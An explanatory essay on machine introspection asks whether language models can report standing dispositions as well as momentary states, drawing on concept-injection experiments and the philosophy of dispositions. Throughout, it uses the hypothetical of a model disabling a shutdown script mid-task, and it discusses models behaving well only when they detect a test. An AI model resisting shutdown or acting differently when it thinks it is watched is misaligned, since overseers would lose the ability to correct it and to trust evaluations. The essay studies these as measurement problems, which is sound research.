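# Can Machine Introspection Reach Standing Dispositions as Well as Momentary States?

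## What separates a momentary state from a standing disposition in a language model?

Machine introspection is an AI system's ability to describe itself accurately because the description depends, through an internal route, on the thing described. Most research on it studies large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models readily discuss their own thoughts and intentions, but they were trained on text in which many people do the same, so a fluent answer may be imitation. Some experiments avoid this problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the internal pattern of a known concept to a model's processing and found that the model could sometimes notice the addition and name the concept.

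That finding concerns a narrow class of self-reports. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own states or tendencies, true or false, and the models Lindsey studied were reporting on what was happening inside them as they answered. Suppose someone asks a model, "Is an unusual thought present now?" and "Would you let yourself be shut down in the middle of a task?" The model answers both by producing words. Whether a "yes" to the first question is true depends on a pattern of numbers that exists while the model processes the question. The truth of its answer to the second depends on how it would act in a situation that has not arisen and may never arise, so nothing that exists at that moment settles it as directly.

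### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it turns any input into an output. A forward pass is one run of the computation over an input. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer draws information from earlier tokens and adds its result to each list. After the last layer, the network turns the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

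Activations are the temporary values a model computes as it processes an input. They depend on both the weights and the input, so they change with each new input while the weights stay the same. For example, a model answering a question about shutdown in an otherwise empty chat has the same weights as a copy that is halfway through a programming job and has just come across a notice that its operator is about to switch it off, but their activations differ.

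A little notation helps here. Write x for an input, h(x) for the activations it produces, and π(a | x) for the probability that the model takes action a when it receives x. (An action usually takes many tokens and so many forward passes. π(a | x) adds up the probabilities of all the continuations that amount to a.) A momentary state is a property of h(x) at a given point in the processing of the present input, for instance that the pattern for "text in capitals" is strong at a certain layer. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do, and it is a property of the whole mapping from inputs to actions. One simple measure of it is

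D(a, C) = the average of π(a | x) over the inputs x in C,

where C is a class of trigger contexts, the inputs in which the disposition would show itself. For the shutdown question, C might be the set of programming tasks during which the model learns that it is about to be switched off, and a might be disabling the script that would do it.

The model gives its report in a questioning context, q. When the question is about an unusual thought, the relevant activations occur in q itself, during the same processing that produces the report. When the question is about shutdown, q usually lies outside C. No shutdown is under way in q, so the activations that would accompany one are absent when the model answers, and the two situations share only the weights. If the model gets the answer by an internal route, h(q) must carry information about D(a, C) that came from the weights.

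Very different tendencies can also have the same average, D. Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 trigger contexts and it disables the script in 30 of them. The model may have had about a 3% chance of doing so in every context. Or the set may include 30 nearly finished tasks, and the model may disable the script in all of those and never otherwise. A plain "no" describes neither tendency well. Somebody has to choose C and a before anyone can mark the model's answer right or wrong, and that choice can change the verdict.

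### Masks and finks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions describes a two-step analysis of words like "poisonous". The first step is to replace the word with an explicit pairing of stimulus conditions and manifestation, and the second is to say what it is for something to have the disposition. "Shutdown-resistant" is a word of this kind, with C as the stimulus conditions and a as the manifestation.

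In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) rejects the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. On that analysis, a thing is disposed at a time to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus at that time. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if something struck it. Lewis credits the refutation to C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994 after it had circulated among philosophers for years.

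Martin's counterexample is the fink, a case in which the stimulus itself removes the disposition. He imagined a machine that cuts the current in a live wire the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live while nothing touches it, yet no current would flow if something did. Lewis added a sorcerer who is ready to cast a spell that changes a fragile glass if anything strikes it. Breaking takes a moment, so the spell can stop it partway. The glass would not break, but it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line. Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the glass is still fragile. A stimulus can also give a thing a disposition it did not have before.

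A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. For example, packing material can stop a glass from breaking in the post without making it less fragile. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* names finks and masks as the two main types of counterexample to the conditional analysis, and describes the view that the analysis is false as standard. Choi and Gundersen defend the analysis, but *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both defenses fail on similar grounds.

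Lewis's repair adds a causal basis, a property of the thing that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. The sorcerer's finkish glass still counts as fragile because it has such a property and would break if something struck it and it kept the property. The repair works less well for the packed glass, which keeps its causal basis throughout and still does not break.

In a language model, the natural candidate for the causal basis of a disposition is some feature of the weights, which makes masks common and finks harder to produce. A developer may mask resistance to shutdown by placing an instruction to accept any shutdown ahead of every conversation, or a filter may block the command that would disable the shutdown script. The resistance returns when the instruction or filter is removed, because the weights never changed. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition (correct or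 not) that it is being tested, can also act as a mask. The model behaves well when it detects a test, but the same weights would produce resistance if it saw no sign of one. Reading a prompt does not ordinarily change the weights, so a test cannot by itself remove the basis for the model's behaviour. A fink requires someone to change the weights between stimulus and response. A developer who stood ready to retrain the model at the first sign of resistance would play the sorcerer's role, but more slowly.

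Finks become easier to produce if one treats the model together with its conversation as the thing under test. If an experimenter asks a model whether it would accept a shutdown, gets a "yes", and then stages a shutdown in the same conversation, the model's promise is now part of its input, and that may be enough to make it comply. Or the question may mention sabotage and so suggest an action the model would not otherwise have taken. In either case the question has changed the disposition it was meant to measure. An experimenter who wants to compare reports with conduct therefore has good reason to collect them in separate conversations.

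One staged test therefore cannot refute a self-report on its own. If a model reports that it would resist and then complies, the report may be false, or something in the test may have masked the disposition. An experimenter could divide C, with one rate for shutdowns that the model takes to be real and another for shutdowns that it takes to be tests. This would also require finding out what the model takes the situation to be, which is itself a momentary state.

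### What counts as introspection

In the philosophy of mind, the usual meaning of "introspection" favours momentary states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, revised 2024) includes a temporal proximity condition, which says that introspection yields knowledge of one's current mental life, or of what lies within a narrow window around it. In an example very close to the shutdown question, a person cannot know by introspection alone that they will feel depressed if their candidate loses the election in November, though they may know what they feel now when they picture the loss. According to the entry, contemporary philosophers also generally do not think people can directly introspect their character traits. On many accounts, people learn about their own traits in much the same way as they learn about anyone else's.

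The line is less clear for beliefs and desires. Mumford (1998) writes in *Dispositions* that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances, yet beliefs are among the most commonly cited objects of introspection. Some definitions of machine introspection deliberately allow for standing states. Zakharova notes in *Missing the Subject* that Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as a system's representation of its "current" mental states, but mean this to include persisting states that are not active at the time.

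Lindsey's definition of introspection in language models has four criteria. The model's description of itself must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the thing described and would have been different had that thing been different. When a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model" only because it learned the phrase in training, the description is accurate but not grounded. The causal influence must be internal, meaning that it doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that notices from its previous sentences that it keeps returning to one subject doesn't meet this criterion, because any reader could notice the same thing. The last criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires the model to register its own state before describing it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the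 network so that it tends to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would have without the stimulation, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is true, but the model registered nothing about its state before producing the word. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet the last criterion.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a much less demanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection. Under this definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links that state or mechanism to the report. They accept as a minimal example a model that infers its sampling temperature, which controls how random its token choices are, from the style of the text it has just written.

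Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that introspection is a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They found no such advantage in their experiments on sampling temperature. Zakharova similarly objects that models base their self-reports on public text that would support judgements about another system just as well.

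Song and colleagues require a form of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) also bases its definition on privileged access. The paper opens with a person's access to "their current state of mind", but the facts it tests concern hypothetical behaviour. Under the definition in the accompanying post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and receives the same question, does not. Of the definitions here, this one fits dispositions most naturally, since it does not restrict when the fact holds or where in the model it resides.

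### Which criteria carry over to a disposition

The accuracy requirement also applies to dispositions, and in one respect it is easier to check for them than for momentary states. An experimenter can draw inputs from C, run the model on them and count how often the behaviour occurs. If the true rate is 3%, a sample of 1,000 runs gives a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or about half a percentage point. Experimenters can't check a thought by counting in this way, which is why Lindsey had to plant one. This check works only if the sample from C is fair and nothing in the set-up masks the behaviour.

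Grounding is harder to establish for a disposition than for a momentary state. For a momentary state, researchers can change the activations and see whether the report changes. For a disposition, they have to change the weights so that D(a, C) changes, usually by further training, and that training may also alter how the model talks about itself. Suppose a developer trains a model to accept shutdowns, using documents that also describe it as a model that accepts them. The model's conduct and self-description will then agree, and different documents would have changed both, but the self-description may not depend on the conduct. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the conduct without giving the model any text about the change, and find that the self-description changed too.

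The internality criterion can apply to dispositions without rewording. A model that reads a log of its earlier runs and concludes that it tends to resist shutdowns fails the criterion, as it should. Written reasoning before the answer is a harder case, because a model could work through the scenario in words and then report the result. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by forbidding written reasoning when models predicted their own behavior.

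Metacognitive representation is the criterion that seems to me-too broad once the target changes, and it is not obvious how to mend it.

In the "love" example, there is an impulse in the activations, and we can ask whether the model detected it or merely acted on it. When the model is simply being questioned, there is no impulse to disable anything. It may well have a stored statement that it accepts shutdowns, much as it stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. That statement represents the disposition, so it technically meets the criterion, even if the model learned it from training text and it misdescribes how the weights dispose the model to behave.

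The lightweight definition admits dispositions most easily. If a model can introspect by inferring its temperature from its own text, it can presumably do so by inferring a habit from its own transcripts, though anyone else who read them could infer the same habit. Song and colleagues propose comparing self-reports with what an outsider could learn using similar computation. A model can answer a question about itself in one short reply, while an outsider needs many runs to measure a 3% tendency. Ten runs would miss the behaviour entirely about 74% of the time (0.97 to the tenth power). A roughly correct self-report could therefore be more accurate than direct measurement that uses the same computation. It would still have to be more accurate than a quick guess based on how similar models generally behave.

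Researchers already sort their work by this distinction. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights that makes models describe behaviours they learned in training. They classify this work as "trait introspection" and Lindsey's as "state introspection", and describe the two as related but distinct. They leave it to future tests whether their method produces introspection in the strict sense of Binder and colleagues.

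A commenter in the online discussion of the Binder study draws the same distinction for people, between noticing a headache coming on and knowing that one tends to be shy among strangers. The commenter doubts that a model has privileged access to facts about its habits, since another model with the same observations could learn them too. This doubt does not extend to cases where the other model would need a large and varied set of records that is hard to assemble. How a model behaves in a real shutdown is probably such a case. But when there are too few records for another model to learn from, an experimenter also has too few to check the model's answer.

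## What do models detect when a concept is injected into them?

Lindsey calls his method of planting concepts in a model "concept injection". He first published such experiments in October 2025, using nine of Anthropic's Claude models.

### How an injection trial works

The experimenter first needs a pattern of activations that represents the concept. Lindsey drew up a random list of 50 words and gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by one of them, such as "bread". He recorded the activations just before the reply and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The result is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents bread in particular. For concepts that one word can't express, he compared two prompts that differ in only one respect, such as a text in capitals and the same text in normal case.

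The next step is to add the vector while the model processes something unrelated. If h is the list of numbers at a chosen layer and v is the concept vector, the experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection. The model has already read an explanation that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The experimenter then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply. On control trials the experimenter asks the same question and adds nothing.

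Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly in a coherent answer. A bread vector makes a model more likely to write about bread, and a model that inferred the injection from those words would fail his internality criterion. One failed reply denied detecting an injected thought, described the model's mental state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then announced an injected thought about amphitheaters. When a model reports a thought in its opening words, the text contains no clue yet, so the information must have come from the activations.

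The yes-or-no question guards against the problem in the "love" example, because a bread vector has no obvious connection to the claim that someone has injected a thought. To make that claim on the trials where it is true, the model has to detect something about its own activations, such as whether they fit the rest of the conversation.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and at a suitable strength. This is a best case, since Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many. The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, which puts the true false-positive rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while strong ones dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" claimed to see a speck of it. Sometimes the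 model denied noticing anything, but the concept still influenced its reply, as when it added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Success also depended on the content and the prompt. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. When Lindsey left out the explanation and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

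### Thoughts, text and intentions

An injected vector might make the model hallucinate text, because the vectors come from activations produced by text. In a second experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated word over it. In separate trials, he asked the model either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. A grader matched the reported thought to one of ten words, so chance was 10%, and the copied sentence had to be exact. All the models scored well above chance on the two tasks together, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was the same as before. Lindsey did not find the result very surprising, since earlier research had shown that middle and late layers hold more abstract information than the raw text. The Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

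The third experiment concerned intentions. Users of Claude can "prefill" a reply by writing its opening words. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind on reading a sentence, prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. But when he injected the "bread" vector over the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, did not have this effect. The text was the same in every condition, so a model judging from the text alone would have kept calling the answer an accident. Opus 4.1 seems to have checked the answer against a record of what it had been about to say.

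This is the closest the injection experiments come to a disposition. But the intention was a set of activations from a moment earlier in the same conversation, and the model could access it because it was still there. Injection also worked best at a different layer, slightly more than halfway through the network. Lindsey concludes from this that the models have several separate mechanisms, each for a different kind of self-report.

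In the fourth experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, so it had little effect on the words the model wrote. Lindsey points out that this kind of control may not require introspection.

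He also warns that the models failed in most trials and that injected vectors don't occur in training or ordinary use. The experiments can confirm that a model detected something and named it correctly, but not the rest of what it says about the experience. The results could also come from a few narrow circuits that each handle one task, so a model that succeeds at one kind of report may fail at another.

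### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey's scoring combined noticing a thought and naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeating Lindsey's main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming. Neither model gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama had 50.

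When the models named the wrong concept, they seem to have detected that something was unusual and then filled in a stock example. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partly detected the content, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald compare this guessing with a well-known account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people invent explanations for processes they can't observe.

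Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the earlier conversation, as if the model had said it, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in a middle or late layer. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones, first appearing at one layer after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that correct naming comes from the vector's continuing effect on the model's word choice, which takes time to override the default guess.

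That conclusion may be too strong for other models and other vectors. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, injected concepts into Claude Sonnet 4.5 only while it read the user's message. In most trials the model still named the concept in its reply, and the injected word appeared only where the model was due to say what the thought was about. The experimenters had written the claim of detection into the reply themselves, so they tested whether the model could name the concept but did not test whether it could notice the injection. They had also chosen vectors that are especially easy for the model to put into words. Still, the result suggests that a model can sometimes retrieve an earlier concept when asked for it, without continued injection.

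### Is the model just more inclined to say yes?

An injection may simply disturb the model and make it likelier to answer "yes" to any question, without the model detecting anything. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Victor Godet that did find such an effect in the smaller model Mistral-22B. Injection raised the score of "yes" about as much for the question whether 1 + 1 = 3 as for the question about injected thoughts. But Godet later gave the model a detection task with no yes-or-no answer, and it still did better than chance.

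Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and Llama and asked them 20 factual or personal questions, with 750 trials for each question. They found little general bias towards answering "yes". In one of the few exceptions, Qwen was injected with unrelated concepts and said in 22.7% of trials that it had a special interest in fruits.

Questions that more closely resembled the original experiment cast more doubt on the self-reports. In one test, Qwen read a conversation between a researcher and another model and had to decide whether the researcher had injected a thought into that model. It had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore doubt that the self-reports at those layers are introspective. Even at a layer and injection strength where Qwen said "yes" much more often about itself than about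 the other model, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent trials. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it accepted either of these claims. Some real sensitivity therefore seems to remain at these layers, but a good part of the raw detection rate could come from a willingness to accept strange claims in this format.

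An earlier version of their paper treated the gap between self-reports and reports about another model as a sign of direct access to internal states. They have since lost confidence in this interpretation. The question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen itself into a similarly long prompt, its detection rate in the early layers also fell. With a short prompt about another system, the gap shrank but often persisted.

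Macar and colleagues tested whether the model detects injected concepts only because they push the network along a single "yes" direction. If so, pushing the opposite way should never produce detection. They took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected A − B in one run and B − A in another. The model reported a thought in both runs 23.3% of the time for pairs of easily detected concepts, and 3.2% of the time for pairs of hard-to-detect ones. A push along a single direction can't explain these cases. They did find one direction that accounts for a substantial part of the difference between easy and hard concepts, but replacing the rest of the vector changed detection by a similar amount.

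Another suggestion is that the model claims to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the injected concept. Lindsey removed the need for an excuse by inviting Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues told models that mentioning any concept would count against them. The models still detected injected concepts at moderate rates, with no false positives.

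Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raise a more general problem, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention might cause both a state and a correct report of it without the report depending on the state. Naming the injected concept is open to this objection, because a bread vector in a late layer can make a model say "bread" directly. Macar and colleagues report that Morris and Plunkett consider the detection half of the experiment the strongest existing test against bypassing, but detection carries almost no information about what was injected.

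### A default "no" that an injection can switch off

Macar and colleagues traced the detection mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, using 500 concepts. They broke the computation in each layer into many small components called features and looked for those that influenced the model's choice between "yes" and "no". They found features in the later layers that promote "no" and called them gates. Gates are most active when nothing is injected, and they weaken as an injection grows stronger in either direction. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of other features, called "evidence carriers", respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. Each carrier contributes only a little, and different concepts activate different carriers, but they act on the same few gates.

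Interventions supported this account. When the researchers reset the leading gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time, so changing the signal that true reports depend on can also produce false ones. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the claim of detection was already written for the model, the reset lowered its rate of correct names from 57.7% to 46.2%. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming are largely separate.

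The default "no" comes from post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma's answers reported a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues followed the change through the published stages of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Training on example answers did not help, and the model began to distinguish injected trials from control trials only after direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In their own training runs, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-positive rate after this method, but 13.5 points below it after training on the better answers alone. The subject of the training data made little difference, so the ability seems to be a by-product of learning to prefer one answer to another.

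Post-training also makes models less likely to report what they register. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives its refusals raised detection at a lower injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Permanently adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used to train it, with no false positives. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in trials where Qwen and Llama denied noticing anything. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control trials, but the later layers suppressed the "yes". A model's statement that it notices nothing is therefore weak evidence that it has registered nothing.

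The finding of zero false positives also holds only for particular prompts. When the prompt described injections as strong associations, or as something "on the tip of your tongue", Gemma and Qwen began to report thoughts that were not there. Gemma also did so when asked to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state.

### Which states can a model put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for the internal patterns that are available for report. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in the activations that would make the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word now or later. They define the J-space as the set of patterns that can be made by combining a few of these directions. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic says in its summary of the research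 that Claude can speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without the J-space.

The J-space matters far more for self-reports. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby before it answered, it said "rugby". They then split each ordinary concept vector, of the kind Lindsey used, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part, scaled to the same size. They found a similar difference when they asked the model about injected thoughts.

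A model can also use information that is not available for it to report. Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but the word "past" was not among the leading J-space patterns as the model read. The word appeared there when the researchers asked when the events took place. The question helped make the information reportable, so a model's failure to mention something unprompted does not show that it lacks the information.

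In a study by Ji-An and colleagues, which Lindsey discusses, models learned from labelled examples to report how far their activations lay along a direction the experimenters had chosen in advance. Lindsey objects that the models may have learned what the examples had in common in meaning, without measuring their activations. If they did measure them, this would be more precise than yes-or-no detection, but it would still only measure activations present in that conversation.

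### An event, with no tendency behind it

In all of these detection trials, the injection changed h(x) for one conversation and left the weights alone, so it did not affect how the model would behave in other conversations without the vector. Lindsey lists behavioural propensities among the things that future experiments might inject. He prefers the term "self-modeling" for a model's predictions of its own behaviour. The distinction between momentary states and standing dispositions is less sharp if an experimenter leaves a vector on permanently, since it then works like an extra weight. Lindsey suspects that models' awareness of propensities learned in training draws partly on similar mechanisms, but his experiments do not test this.

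One of the concepts injected into Opus 4.1 was "shutdown". The model noticed the injection, connected it to the right idea, and claimed an emotional response that the experiment could not check. It had detected an event in its current computation rather than a tendency to act, so the trial gave no evidence about whether it would disable a shutdown script in the middle of a programming task.

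## By what routes could a model know what it would do?

Suppose a model says that it would let its operator switch it off in the middle of a programming job, and it does so in 97 of every 100 such jobs. The correct answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The model could have used general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, a record of its own past conduct, a simulation of the shutdown, a stored representation of the trait, or a decision it made on the spot. Each route fails in different circumstances, so an experimenter can often tell from a model's mistakes which one it used. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about much the same routes in people.

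### General knowledge of AI assistants

Language models learn from a great deal of text about AI assistants. A model that has learned that assistants accept shutdowns can generate the same description of itself. Its answer then estimates a typical assistant's D(a, C), the average rate of the behaviour across the trigger contexts. This estimate is accurate for a typical model but wrong for one whose training has made it unusual, which is the kind of model a developer would most want to find out about.

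The generic-subject control can reveal this route. The experimenter asks the model the same question about itself and about AI agents in general, then checks which answer better predicts the model's conduct. If both predict it equally well, there is no reason to think the model used information about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran this control in *Strangers to Themselves* and found that answers about the model itself predicted its conduct no better than answers about AI agents in general. Another sign of this route is that the model's answer stays the same after a developer has changed its conduct.

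According to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), people explain their own behaviour in a similar way. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it.

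Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, compared people's explanations of their own judgements with outsiders' predictions. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant's intelligence and three other qualities, then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file said how such details would influence them. The two groups' answers correlated between 0.77 and 0.99. On intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, the true effects correlated 0.94 with the readers' explanations and 0.98 with the observers' predictions. On the other three ratings, the readers' correlations with the true effects lay between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did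 about as badly.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues now set a similar requirement for language models. However, Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and most of the experiments concerned the causes of a past choice rather than a future choice. Critics also objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant study found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

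General knowledge about people can predict their behaviour better than their own self-reports do. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) examined people's belief that they are kinder and more generous than their peers, and *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) summarises the results. Before a charity drive, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, while the students expected only 56% of their peers to buy one. In fact, 43% did. In a laboratory game, 84% said they would cooperate with their partner, while the students expected 64% of others to cooperate, and 61% did. The students knew fairly accurately how people in general would behave but did not apply that knowledge to themselves.

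People's predictions about themselves can be informative even when they exaggerate their own virtue, but they may be little better than other people's predictions. Those who say they will vote may be much more likely to vote than those who say they won't, even if both groups overstate their chances. But in one study of voting, people's predictions about themselves correlated 0.51 with what they did, compared with 0.48 for predictions by peers who had five pieces of information about them. Dunning adds that peers who know a person well can predict important matters better than the person can. For example, roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' relationships would last.

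### A record of past conduct

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people learn about their own character in much the same way as they learn about anyone else's, by noticing what they say and do. The psychologist Daryl Bem turned a similar idea into self-perception theory, according to which people often infer their attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances. Someone who notices that they always leave parties early may conclude that they do not enjoy parties much.

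Most language models begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the only behavior of their own they can observe is in their current context. A developer could change this by giving the model logs of its earlier runs. The logs would support an accurate answer if there were many of them and they covered the situations that trigger the behavior in question, not just obvious tests. Logs can also be out of date if they come from an earlier version of the model with different weights.

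Three observations would suggest that a model relies on a record: its accuracy drops without its logs, another model with the same logs does as well, and false logs produce false answers. Blandfort and Pawar found that a separate model did at least as well as the original when both saw the original's measured history. Bem made the same argument about people, writing that if their reports match those of observers, there is no need to suppose that they have "a fount of privileged knowledge".

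Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment in which Valins and Ray showed slides to people who feared snakes. Some slides showed snakes, and others showed the word "shock" just before an electric shock. The participants also heard a fake heartbeat that they believed was their own, which sped up for the word but not for the snakes. When asked to approach a live boa constrictor, they went closer than people who believed the sounds were just noise. But the fake heartbeat didn't change their answers when they were asked directly how frightened they were of snakes. Showing a model its own logs could likewise change its behavior without changing its self-reports, and a later test would then measure a tendency that the logs had altered.

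### Simulation

A model can also predict its behavior by running the imagined case through its own network. Let x be a real context that triggers the disposition, such as a half-finished programming job containing a shutdown notice, and let x′ be a description of such a context. When someone asks the model what it would do, it processes x′ with the same weights that would process x, and it can report its response to x′ as a forecast of its response to x. It may do this in written reasoning or within the forward passes that produce a one-word answer. The forecast is accurate to the extent that π(a | x′), the probability of action a given the description, is close to π(a | x), the probability of a in the real context.

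If training has made the model unusual, its simulation will be unusual in the same way, which is an advantage over general knowledge. But the described situation x′ is never quite the same as the real situation x. The description may leave out details that would have changed the response, such as hours of work on the task or an angry message from a user. The model may also respond differently because it can tell that the case is hypothetical. And a single simulation gives only one response, which is too little to estimate a rate. A model that disables the script in 3% of cases will nearly always simulate a case in which it complies, and then report that it would comply.

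FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, measured how far imagined choices can differ from real ones. Each participant had £20 and could spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to weaken or prevent a painful electric shock to another person. Participants could keep whatever was left, multiplied by a random number of up to ten. Twenty people believed the choice was real and watched the shocks on video, though the video was a recording and the other person was working with the experimenters. They kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep any money.

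The researchers then tried three more versions, all hypothetical, each including more of the real set-up than the last. People kept more money at each step. In the fullest version they met the other person, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 trials with imaginary money. Their choices did not differ significantly from the real ones, though only 15 people took part in this version, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that a sparse description leaves people a lot to imagine, and that a moral rule against harming others then matters more to them than imaginary money. Because different people took part in each version, the study compares groups and does not measure how well any one person could have forecast their own choice.

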